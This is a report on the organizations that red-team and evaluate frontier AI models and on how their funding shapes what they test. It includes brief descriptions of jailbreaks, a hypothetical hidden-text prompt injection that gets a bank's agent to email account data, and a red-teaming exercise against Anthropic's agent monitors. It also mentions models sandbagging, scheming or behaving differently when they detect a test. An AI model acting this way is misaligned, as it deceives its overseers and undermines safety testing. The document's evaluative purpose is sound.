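# Venture-Funded AI Red-Teaming Firms and Nonprofit Dangerous-Capability Evaluators

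## Who tests frontier AI models and where the money comes from

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models for dangerous abilities before release, and since OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023 they have also let outside organizations do some of the testing. These evaluators test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether the protections against such uses work. Some also study whether a model might act in ways that nobody intended. Their findings often appear in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model.

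In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, estimated that the field has a few dozen organizations worldwide. Developers work with them by choice. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. Six AI companies signed a voluntary document with President Trump in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. An unreleased model is therefore evaluated only if its developer agrees to give access and someone covers the cost. Venture capital funds back some evaluators, while foundations and private donors support others. People in the field disagree about how much the source of the money affects which dangers get tested and how much the public learns about the results.

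### The course of an engagement

Every outside assessor of OpenAI's models signs a non-disclosure agreement, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI offers all of them direct payment or credits for using its models, though some decline on principle. Payment does not depend on what the assessor finds.

The developer usually gives testers a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point before release. For more sensitive tests, it may provide a version without the usual protections. A public model refuses many dangerous requests and filters around it block others, so a tester who meets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past these protections. OpenAI has therefore given cybersecurity and biology testers versions with and without them. It has also let several organizations read the model's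 chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because this may reveal that the model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI turned off its biological content filters and supplied several checkpoints, including a "railfree" one that had no learned tendency to refuse requests. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose the methods. It used four sets of difficult biology questions, with scores from PhD-level experts for comparison; three sets of tasks in which the model worked through many steps with software tools; and open-ended probing by its own scientists.

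On World-Class Bio, a question set about matters that only a handful of specialists know, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. A DNA synthesis task produced a more worrying result. Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the model had to design sequences that would evade this screening. The railfree version got past one commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts, using a method that biologists already knew about and that SecureBio judged inconvenient for a real attacker. The version with its protections in place refused the task, so a tester with access only to that version would have missed this ability.

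The evaluator then writes up its findings. SecureBio sends the developer an advance copy so the developer can point out confidential business information, and publishes its own report where disclosure is appropriate. OpenAI reviews outside publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them, and often puts a summary in the system card. The developer decides what to fix and whether to release the model.

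Short testing periods limit what evaluators can test, regardless of who pays them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days of testing. SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

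Some outside assessors review a developer's testing methods but run no tests themselves. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, it worried that a malicious user might retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI did such retraining itself. It asked outsiders to review the method, reasoning that few organizations beyond the large laboratories have the equipment to repeat the experiment. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change its procedure.

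The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, calls this kind of review "confirmation". It uses "robustness" for assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods, and "supplementation" when they add expertise or staff to the developer's internal team. The distinction matters for funding because supplementation is close to ordinary contracting, where the client naturally pays and sets the task, whereas confirmation and robustness testing are worth having only if the assessor is free to reach a conclusion the client dislikes.

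### Capabilities, safeguards and control

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The DNA task is an example from biology. In cybersecurity, the usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide a piece of text inside a deliberately vulnerable computer system and the model succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves the text. Irregular, a security company, has run such exercises on OpenAI's models. The exercises carry some risk themselves. OpenAI disclosed that, in one case, a configuration error in Irregular's testing environment gave the models access to the public internet, which the exercise was supposed to prevent. A high score in a capability evaluation means that the model needs strong protections, not that it is unsafe to release.

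Misuse-safeguard testing examines those protections. Gray Swan, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, runs a standing competition called Arena in which outsiders try to make AI models misbehave, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Arena is red-teaming in the usual sense of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company's own announcement of a funding round, reports more than 15,000 participants.

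A simpler way to test safeguards is to send requests without trying to trick the model. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio sent it a mix of harmless and high-risk biology requests. The model answered 99% of the harmless requests properly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Within weeks, SecureBio tested both the model's capabilities, with its safeguards off, and the safeguards themselves.

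Loss-of-control evaluations test whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice and stop it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, concentrates on these evaluations. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 red-teaming exercise against the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal agents. The exercise tested the company's ability to catch misbehavior, which tests of the model's knowledge would not reveal.

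Loss of control is also the hardest of these dangers to test for, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the same problem, was less gloomy. He told NPR that test results reveal little about untested settings, but that he saw fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue any long-term goal.

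### Revenue, investment and gifts

Evaluators get money from developers, investors, donors, governments and enterprise customers (businesses that use AI but don't build frontier models). What an evaluator owes in return depends on the form of the funding.

Revenue is payment for work. A developer pays for an evaluation, or a company pays to have its customer-service agent attacked before releasing it to the public. Governments can be customers too. The European AI Office, the European Union's supervisor for AI, pays METR for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks. Once the evaluator has delivered the work, it owes the payer nothing more, although it may well hope for another contract.

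Investors buy a share of the company. Unlike lenders, they cannot demand their money back on a fixed date, but they expect the share to become worth far more than they paid. Vals AI, for example, builds tests of how well models do professional work. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised it, reported in August that Vals had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Those investors make a substantial profit only if a later buyer or the stock market values the company much more highly, so Vals has to grow. Companies sometimes report investment and revenue together, which makes them easy to confuse. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, Irregular announces $80 million in funding, which is the total investors have put in, and "millions in annual revenue", which is what customers pay in a year.

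Gifts come as donations or as grants, which usually carry a stated purpose. The giver receives neither a service nor an ownership stake. The recipient has no investors to satisfy, but it has to find new money when a grant runs out, and foundations have their own priorities. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had gathered more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. Most of the main funders it named are philanthropic, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences. Another, the AI Safety Fund, is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, so a grant can carry the industry's support indirectly.

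Some support comes as free use of models rather than cash. Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text, and a long series of tests uses many tokens. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses a significant quantity of free tokens from them. SecureBio asks some firms to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts nothing from others, and it discloses in each public report which arrangement applied.

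The table describes ten organizations as of autumn 2026. Apollo Research (2026) left the nonprofit sector in January and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Apollo focuses on scheming by AI models, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

| Organization | Legal form | Main source of money | Main work |
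|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Company | Venture capital, some revenue | Cyber tests of frontier models |
| Gray Swan | Company | Venture capital, customers' payments | Attack testing, software that blocks attacks |
| Haize Labs | Part of Beacon Software since September 2026 | Its owner; earlier, investors and clients | Stress-testing of AI agents |
| Vals AI | Company | Venture capital, customers' payments | Private tests of models on professional tasks |
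| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Seed (early-stage) investment, some philanthropy | Scheming evaluations, agent-monitoring software |
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations | Loss-of-control evaluations |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Grants, cost payments from some firms | Biological capability and safeguard tests |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Grants and donations | Research on how models behave |
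| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Grants | Research on robustness, red-teaming |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Grants and donations | Research on loss of control |

A testing firm's role can change quickly. Haize Labs tested AI systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Air Canada before Beacon Software, a Toronto firm that buys small software businesses and adds AI to their products, bought it for an undisclosed sum. According to BetaKit's *Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (2026), the Haize team will now help build the AI tools that Beacon supplies to the companies it owns, whose customers include campgrounds and construction firms. The article leaves open whether any testing for frontier developers will continue.

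The investor-backed companies in the table focus more on security and reliability, which ordinary businesses also pay to have tested, while the nonprofits focus more on biology and loss of control. Funding may explain much of this pattern. An airline that runs an AI agent, for example, has a reason to pay for attack testing but not for a virology exam.

But even donor-funded evaluators need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project and sits on Apollo's board, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. METR's experience gives this some support. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several companies, METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with them had affected the design of the process.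 One result was that METR, which took no money from the companies, offered them a "silent exit", a way to drop out unannounced.

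## Venture capital and the need to grow

A nonprofit evaluator can keep doing the same work for as long as its donors give the same amount each year. A company that has sold shares to a venture capital fund has to grow, because of how venture funds make money.

### How a venture fund earns its return

A venture fund pools money from investors such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, usually for about ten years. The firm that manages the fund invests the money in perhaps a few dozen young companies, and typically charges a yearly fee of around 2% and keeps about a fifth of the profits. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the fund gets most of its cash from exits, in which a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange.

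Most young companies fail or sell for little, so a fund's result depends on the few that do extremely well. To triple its money, a hypothetical $500 million fund must return $1.5 billion. If it owns 15% of a startup that sells for $100 million, it receives $15 million, or 1% of that target. If the startup sells for $4.5 billion, the fund receives $675 million, or 45%. The $100 million sale might make the founders rich, but it would hardly affect the fund's result. Fund managers therefore look for companies that could become enormous, and they would often rather see a company try for that and fail than settle early for a modest success.

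Investors also get a say in how the company is run. They usually buy preferred shares, while founders and employees hold common shares. When someone buys the company, preferred shareholders can normally either take back their original investment before anyone else is paid or take their percentage of the price. They can often veto a sale of the company or the issue of shares that rank above their own. The investor that leads a round commonly takes a seat on the board, which hires and dismisses the chief executive. Founders who keep most of the votes can resist their investors for years, but this becomes harder if they need more money.

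Companies raise money in rounds: a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. Each round puts a price on the whole company. A round that values the company at less than the previous one did is called a "down round". When this happens, earlier investors' contracts often give them extra shares at the founders' expense, employees' options to buy shares may become worthless, and recruits and customers hear about the lower valuation. Founders therefore try hard to raise each round at a higher valuation than the last.

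### Irregular from 2023 to 2026

Irregular is a useful example because it tests models for several frontier developers and its founders have talked openly about money. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, who met at Tel Aviv University's debating club and both served in Israeli military intelligence, started it in 2023 as Pattern Labs. In CTech's April interview *We're aiming to build the next Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike* (2026), they say they found their first clients by asking AI developers which security problems they could not solve and offering to work on those problems for free. This led them to OpenAI and Anthropic.

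The company built a platform that simulates cyberattacks by and against AI models. It also developed SOLVE, a system for scoring the difficulty of cybersecurity challenges. These scores help evaluators interpret results, since completing many exercises shows little if they were all easy. In its funding announcement, Irregular (2025) reported that the UK government and Anthropic use SOLVE, including in Anthropic's assessment of Claude 4's cyber risks. The company also wrote a paper with the research organization RAND on the theft of AI models, and another with Anthropic on using specialized hardware to protect model weights and users' data.

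On its website, Irregular lists o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 as OpenAI models whose system cards cite its evaluations. Sequoia Capital, which co-led the investment, adds GPT-4 in its post *Partnering with Irregular*. The addition may come from an error in Irregular's press release, where the list begins "GPT-4 o3". Irregular and its investor have an interest in making its record look good, but anyone can check these citations in the public system cards.

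The $80 million that Irregular announced in September 2025 combined its seed and Series A rounds, according to Wilson Sonsini, which advised the company. Sequoia first invested $30 million. A second round of about $50 million followed within weeks and included Sequoia again, along with Redpoint Ventures and Swish Ventures. Several founders of other security and cloud companies also invested their own money. Neither Irregular nor Sequoia gave a valuation in its announcement, but Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports $450 million, citing CNBC.

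Irregular has announced "millions" in revenue without giving an exact figure, but Lahav and Nevo told CTech that in 2025 they signed several contracts worth at least a million dollars each, which made the company profitable "almost by accident". This seems to have been unusual, since The Information reported in July 2025 that revenue remained modest at startups that safeguard AI models.

By its founders' account, Irregular did not need outside money to survive. Lahav said he and Nevo realized how large the opportunity was after Anthropic executives told them they were worth two hours of the executives' time each week. They want Irregular to do for AI what Check Point, an Israeli company known for its firewalls, did for the early internet.

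A year later, Irregular was raising money at a higher valuation. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, from September 2026, reported that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading the new round, which had not closed and could still change in size. Irregular did not respond to Globes' questions. The configuration error in Irregular's testing environment, which several developers had disclosed over the summer, evidently did not deter these investors. The company's staff had grown from 40 in April to 50. Globes gave no revenue figure for 2026.

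Irregular's list of partners is a poor guide to its revenue, because it is hard to tell how many of the well-known names paid for its work. In *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*, from September 2025, Holmes reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all hired Irregular. But a year later, in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, Nevo, describing the past year, said that Google and OpenAI had "become our clients". He may have been speaking loosely, or some of the earlier work may have been unpaid, given how the founders started.

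### How much Irregular would have to earn

If the investors who valued Irregular at $450 million want ten times their money, the company would have to be worth $4.5 billion. If an acquirer or stock market investors would pay ten times its yearly revenue, it would need revenue of $450 million a year to reach that value. Both multiples are assumptions, and because they are equal, the required yearly revenue equals the $450 million valuation.

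The real target would be higher because of dilution: when a company issues new shares to raise money, existing shareholders own a smaller part of it. If Irregular held two more rounds and sold 15% of itself in each, the 2025 investors would keep about 72% of their original stake. For them to make ten times their money, the company would have to be worth about $6.2 billion, with revenue of roughly $620 million.

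METR reported contributions of $13.6 million for 2024. Irregular's target, ignoring dilution, is 33 times that. The figures aren't directly comparable, because METR received its money and Irregular's target is a hypothetical goal some years away, but the gap gives a sense of how differently the two organizations have to plan.

If Irregular's revenue settled at $13.6 million a year, the company could pay a good team and test models indefinitely. At ten times revenue, though, it would be worth $136 million, less than a third of the valuation at which its investors bought in. If it sold at that price and its preferred shares carried the usual terms, the investors would take back their $80 million and leave $56 million for the founders, staff and any other shareholders. That would be a comfortable result for two founders who started by working for free. But the investors would only get their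 money back, a disappointing result for a fund that needs a few enormous successes.

The result depends heavily on the revenue multiple, and ten may look low now. Corma, another Israeli company backed by Sequoia, builds AI models that defend businesses against cyberattacks. Globes' *Defensive AI agents co Corma raises $125m at $1b valuation* estimates its recurring revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, which implies a multiple between 10 and 50. Prices elsewhere in the sector are high too. Reuters' *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn* (2026) reports that investors valued Armadin, whose AI agents act like hackers to find weaknesses, at more than $2.5 billion in October. Redpoint joined that round as a new investor.

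But investors pay these prices for young companies they expect to grow fast. By the time a fund sells its shares, growth has usually slowed and buyers pay less for each dollar of revenue. The table shows the yearly revenue Irregular would need under different multiples, ignoring dilution.

| Multiple of revenue that buyers pay | Company must be worth $4.5 billion | Company must be worth $15 billion |
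|---|---|---|
| 10 | $450 million | $1.5 billion |
| 25 | $180 million | $600 million |
| 50 | $90 million | $300 million |

The $15 billion column is a tenfold return on the $1.5 billion valuation that Globes reported. Investors who join later usually accept a smaller multiple, because the company has already survived its riskiest years. To triple their money, Thrive and Greenoaks would need the company to reach $4.5 billion, which would also give the 2025 investors a tenfold return. Even the lowest figure in the table is more than six times METR's contributions in 2024.

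If "millions" in 2025 meant $10 million, which is probably generous, revenue would have to grow by about 61% a year for eight years to reach $450 million.

It is also unclear who would pay. A Hebrew profile of the company in Globes describes staff who felt that only five laboratories and three governments knew about the abilities they saw in new models. If those eight were the only customers, each would have to pay about $56 million a year, many times the size of a contract in the low millions. A large developer could perhaps afford that, but it would be a lot to spend on one outside tester. A company with such a target would more likely look for other customers or sell the developers something besides tests.

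In its post about Irregular, Sequoia wrote that the company had "much room to grow". It argued that, outside large companies and those built around cloud computing, businesses had only begun to adopt AI, and that the market for securing AI was still young. Sequoia said Irregular's work today would protect "the enterprises of tomorrow".

### What the money buys

One serious argument for taking venture money is speed. Irregular raised $50 million within weeks of raising its first $30 million, while FAR.AI gathered its $30 million in commitments from many funders over the course of 2025. New models come out every few months, so an evaluator that spends much of the year raising money may find the models it planned to study already out of date.

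Pay is probably a stronger argument for venture funding. People who can attack AI systems, or build tests that a frontier model can't easily pass, can also work for the developers. In July 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had signaled raises for some staff after Meta recruited several of its people. A nonprofit has no shares to offer, but a startup can give employees options that may become very valuable, which lets it compete for people it could not afford on salary alone. Employees with options also care about growth, because the options pay off only if the company's value rises.

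Large-scale testing also needs computing power and careful engineering. Lahav told Globes that Irregular runs models from several laboratories at once, sometimes with dozens or hundreds of copies of each. CTech's *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta’s models* quotes industry executives who say that thousands of tests can run for days, some for as long as 72 hours. Someone has to build the simulated networks, protect unreleased models from theft, and watch what the models do. Investors can pay for this before any customer does. A foundation could too, though it might hesitate to put $50 million into one two-year-old organization.

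Irregular's history counts partly against this case. The company had completed SOLVE, its paper with RAND and the evaluations cited in system cards before it announced its funding, and its founders say that customers' contracts made it profitable that year. It seems to have earned its reputation mostly without the $80 million. Funding and experienced security staff also did not prevent the configuration error of 2026. The venture money clearly let Irregular hire more people and run more tests for more laboratories at the same time. This added capacity has some value to the public as well as to shareholders if frontier developers release models faster than existing evaluators can examine them.

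### Patient investors and evidence of pressure

A defender of venture funding can reply that the worked example assumes an impatient investor who cares only about returns, and not all investors are like that. Sequoia announced in 2021 that it would hold shares in its companies through an open-ended fund, without the usual ten-year limit. Foundations and wealthy individuals sometimes accept a lower return from companies whose purpose they support. Founders may also keep control of the board, and a profitable company can decline to raise more money.

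A fund without an end date can wait fifteen years for its return, but it still seeks a large one. An investor who cares about the mission may settle for less. If Irregular's investors wanted to triple their money instead of multiplying it by ten, the company would need revenue of $135 million at the same revenue multiple, which is still ten times METR's contributions. The need to grow would disappear only if investors were content to get back their money or little more, and such an investment would resemble a grant. The announcements by Irregular and Sequoia don't suggest that any investor accepted such terms. Profitability is a better defense against pressure to grow. Irregular could have stayed small in 2025, and as long as it makes money it can turn down investors whose plans it dislikes.

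Lahav and Nevo say they raised money because they already wanted to build a very large company. If so, their investors may have caused little of the growth that followed. Founders who want to build the next CrowdStrike go to venture funds, while those who want to study one danger carefully may never do so. Venture-backed evaluators would then test different things from nonprofits even if investors never pressed them to.

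Showing that the pressure to grow affects a company's work would require evidence that the work changed after the company took venture money, in ways its founders had not already planned. Useful evidence would include the share of staff time spent on frontier models before and after a funding round, or a record of tests that a firm dropped because they could not earn enough. Board papers or former employees might reveal that an investor objected to unprofitable work. A shift toward business customers just before a firm needed to raise money again would be stronger evidence than a gradual shift over several years.

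By these standards, there is little public evidence that investors have pushed Irregular away from frontier testing, and some evidence against it. Nevo told Globes in September 2026 that the company's work with the major laboratories had expanded over the previous year. He also said that Irregular now helps train models to be safer, which could be a response to growth targets or a service that clients wanted. Gray Swan and Haize Labs also took investors' money and moved further toward business customers, but they may have wanted to do so anyway.

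Apollo Research may provide a better test, because it took investment when it left the nonprofit sector and still studies scheming. If its staff and interests stay much the same, comparing what it tests and publishes before and after the change in funding would show investors' influence more clearly than any comparison between Irregular and METR. The comparison will need several years of work from each period, and Apollo has been a company for less than a year.

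## From testing AI laboratories to selling enterprise security

Only a few companies train frontier models, but many thousands of businesses use them for customer service, programming and office work. A testing firm that needs to grow will eventually seek customers among these businesses. Gray Swan and Haize Labs both became known for attacking frontier models, then moved toward ordinary businesses. Gray Swan still works with the laboratories, and Haize has been sold.

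### Why businesses are the larger market

A firm that charged each frontier developer $2 million a year for testing would earn $20 million from ten clients, though there may be fewer than ten such developers. It could earn the same by selling $100,000 annual subscriptions to 200 businesses, and it would still have thousands of others to approach.

Experts have to examine each new model separately, so ten assessments take about ten times as much work as one. Software is expensive to write, but each further customer adds only some computing and support costs. Customers also pay for it every year until they cancel. Investors usually pay more for a dollar of this annual recurring revenue than for a dollar of fees from one-off projects, which the company has to win one at a time.

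HiddenLayer, an Austin company founded in 2022, gives an idea of the size of this market. It checks businesses' AI models for tampering, attacks them to find weaknesses and monitors them in use. According to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026), HiddenLayer gained more than 50 new customers in a year. The company's chief executive said recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold, to tens of millions of dollars.

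Individual researchers have followed the same path. In late 2024 Denis Shilov thought of a universal jailbreak, a single prompt meant to work on every leading model. By May 2026 he was running White Circle, a Paris startup. *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as controlling AI in the workplace. The jailbreak mattered most to the developers whose filters it defeated, but the business he built on it serves companies that use their models.

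### Assessments, testing tools and filters

A testing firm could sell three different products to a bank that is preparing a chatbot to answer customers' questions and look up their accounts.

The first is an assessment, in which specialists attack the chatbot for a few weeks and report what they found. If the bank switches to a newer model a month later, some findings may no longer apply, and the bank has to pay the specialists to test again. Most outside evaluations of frontier models are assessments.

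A continuous testing tool is software that the bank's own programmers can run whenever they like. One example is Promptfoo, which many large companies use. Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo* explains that users write test prompts, the answers they expect and the criteria for judging them. The program then sends the prompts to the model and checks the answers automatically. It can repeat the tests after every change and compare the old and new versions to see whether anything has broken. It also simulates attacks. Using such a tool is much cheaper than hiring specialists every month, but it may miss an attack that a skilled person would have invented.

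Once the chatbot is in service, a runtime filter checks customers' messages and the model's replies, and blocks those that break the bank's rules. Fortune (2024) reported that Citi and Dropbox used a filter of this kind from Lakera, a Zurich startup, and that both companies' investment arms had invested in Lakera.

A good filter is hard to build because attacks are rare. Suppose a bank's chatbot receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that catches 95 of the attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless messages will block about 10,000 harmless messages a day, and the bank would soon turn it off. Filter makers therefore need many examples of real attacks to train their software to tell an attack from an odd but innocent question.

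An assessment gives the client information, which may be unwelcome, and a filter protects the client. A firm that sells both has a reason to look hard for weaknesses, because each one it finds helps sell the filter, but less reason to look for problems that no filter can fix.

### Gray Swan's three products

Gray Swan's founders, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, are on the faculty at Carnegie Mellon and have spent about a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* credits Fredrikson with helping to develop model inversion, a way of extracting information about a model's training data. Kolter worked on models with guaranteed robustness, meaning a mathematical proof that certain small changes to the input cannot change the answer. Their team also created benchmarks, or standard tests, for harmful outputs and hazardous knowledge in language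 models. Wing says laboratories and governments use these benchmarks to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Gray Swan now sells a system with three connected parts, Arena, Shade and Cygnal. Arena is where it keeps a step-by-step record of each attack. Link says in the company's funding announcement that it has more than one million of these records. Gray Swan uses them to train the models behind Shade and Cygnal. Shade is an AI agent that tests a customer's system by attacking it before release and again as the customer updates it. Cygnal is a runtime filter that enforces rules each customer writes. Gray Swan claims that Cygnal is faster and more accurate than its competitors, but the announcement includes no measurements to support this.

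Wing and another venture firm, Madrona, jointly led the $40 million Series A that Gray Swan announced on May 28, 2026. The company said it would use the money to expand sales and marketing, deepen its work with frontier laboratories and hire more people. It had over 20 customers at the time. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* names five AI developers that use its products: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind. That leaves perhaps 15 to 20 other customers, so Gray Swan still had few enterprise clients.

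The company's recurring revenue rose more than tenfold in two quarters, though, according to Madrona. Madrona doesn't give the starting figure, so revenue could have grown from $200,000 to $2 million or from $2 million to $20 million. It also doesn't say how much of the increase came from laboratories.

Gray Swan's partnership with Snowflake, which runs a platform where businesses store and analyze data, could bring it many more customers. Gray Swan has built its Cygnal filter into Snowflake's AI products, so Snowflake's customers can turn it on within the platform without installing new software. Snowflake's investment arm also joined the Series A, which gives Snowflake a stake in the filter's success.

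Gray Swan's work for the AI laboratories helps it sell to other customers. Eleven recent system cards cite the company, and Madrona says Gray Swan was the only outside security partner named in the card for Mythos, a model that Anthropic released to a restricted group because of its hacking ability. Wing calls the relationship with the laboratories "a wedge into the enterprise". Even if a bank's security team cannot judge an AI tester's methods, it can see that OpenAI and Anthropic trust the tester with unreleased models.

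### How much laboratory testing carries over to a bank

Madrona goes further and argues that Gray Swan's "product and its lab work are the same work". Arena's participants attack frontier models before release, Shade tries the same attacks on businesses' systems, and Cygnal blocks them in daily use. If Madrona is right, selling to banks would not detract from testing for laboratories, because each attack found for either customer would help protect the other.

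The argument works well for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. A fraudster might send a bank a letter that includes, in white type on a white background, an instruction to email a customer's account history to a certain address. The bank's agent may follow the instruction as if it came from the bank. If the agent runs on a frontier model, the weakness lies partly in that model, so a trick that Arena's participants discovered may also work on the bank's agent.

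Jailbreaks carry over less completely. The same trick, such as asking the model to play a character with no rules, might work on both systems. But the developer worries that someone will obtain instructions for a weapon, while the bank worries that its chatbot will promise a customer a loan at 1%. A filter trained to recognize dangerous chemistry would not flag the loan offer, so Cygnal's customers need to write their own rules.

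Other laboratory tests have little to offer the bank, as the table shows.

| Test | What a frontier developer wants to know | What the bank wants to know | Does the work carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Can hidden text take control of the model's actions? | Can a letter make our agent leak data? | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | Can people get help with serious harm? | Can customers make the chatbot break our rules? | The attack methods do, the forbidden content mostly doesn't |
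| Scheming | Does the model secretly pursue its own aims? | Does the agent follow our rules, for whatever reason? | In part |
| Hacking ability | Could the model break into well-defended systems? | Could criminals with such a model break into ours? | Very little |
| Weapons knowledge | Could the model help someone make a biological weapon? | Nothing | No |
| Autonomy | Could the model act, or improve AI systems, without human control? | Does the agent finish the tasks we give it? | Very little |

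OpenAI's published lists also show how much the testing needs of AI laboratories and businesses differ. OpenAI gives biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming as examples of what its outside testers evaluate. *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo* (OpenAI, 2026) names prompt injections, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools and agents that break company policy as things businesses need to test for. No item appears on both lists, though this exaggerates the gap somewhat, because OpenAI also has outsiders attack its models with jailbreaks.

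The two also need different levels of certainty, even where they test for the same thing. A filter that stops 99% of attempts to get a discount out of a bank's chatbot is a good product, because the bank can absorb the cost of the rest. A safeguard against biological weapons has to hold up against a determined expert with weeks to spare, because a single success could be catastrophic. Finding the rare attack that works takes more time and skill than most businesses have reason to pay for.

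Madrona's claim is therefore largely right about attack testing, which is Gray Swan's main business, but wrong about frontier testing in general. For example, the Gray Swan team's benchmark of hazardous knowledge helped build the reputation that attracts businesses, but a bank would have no use for the benchmark itself.

The overlap may grow as businesses let AI agents handle money, code and private records, because they will care more about whether an agent acts outside its instructions and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research now sells software that monitors agents, which suggests that its work on scheming has some commercial use. A similar change seems less likely for tests of dangerous biological capabilities.

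### Haize Labs and its sale to Beacon

Leonard Tang started Haize Labs in 2024, and it broke models for the companies that made them. When VentureBeat asked its founders that year whether they feared developers would sue, they answered that the developers were excited to work with them. The venture firm General Catalyst led a $12.5 million seed round that August. Simplify's *Haize Labs*, a profile on a jobs site, repeats a report that the company's valuation had reached $100 million seven months after it began.

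Haize soon began selling large companies a platform for evaluating and monitoring their AI systems, according to Dina (2026) in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, and it helped small businesses for free. By May 2026 it had gone from finding faults in other companies' AI to building its own agents. On its recruiting page, Haize Labs described itself as "the AI that builds the AI" and said its technology could teach agents to become experts in any field. In a job advertisement, *Vertical AI Lead*, it sought someone to run its agent business in each industry and take responsibility for profit and loss.

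Beacon announced on September 17, 2026 that it had bought Haize. Tang became Beacon's vice president of AI research, and his co-founder Steve Li joined him. By then Beacon owned 45 software companies, whose customers include schools, utilities and manufacturers. BetaKit reported that Beacon was attracted partly by Haize's free work for family restaurants and immigration law firms.

Haize began moving away from testing while it was still independent, and the sale completed that change. Investors may have encouraged it, since at the reported valuation they would have needed Haize to reach $1 billion to make ten times their money. But as with Irregular, the founders may have wanted the change anyway.

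General Catalyst had invested in both Haize and Beacon, and had led Beacon's $225 million funding round three months before the sale (Dina, 2026, *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*). If Beacon paid partly in shares, General Catalyst would have exchanged a stake in Haize for more of Beacon. Neither the price nor the form of payment is public, so it is unclear whether the seed investors made or lost money.

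Beacon and Haize published no plan for Haize's existing customers, according to Simplify. Anthropic and OpenAI can probably replace Haize without much trouble, since Gray Swan and others offer similar attack testing. The loss would be more serious if a buyer took over the only team able to run a certain kind of test, or a team that held private test questions no model had seen. An ordinary sale does not oblige the new owner to keep testing frontier models or to pass the methods on to someone who will.

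### When a frontier developer buys the tester

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a different problem, because Promptfoo's software tests models that OpenAI makes. OpenAI announced the agreement in March 2026 and planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. Promptfoo had 23 employees and had raised $23.6 million. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo reported that 350,000 developers had used the software, along with teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500.

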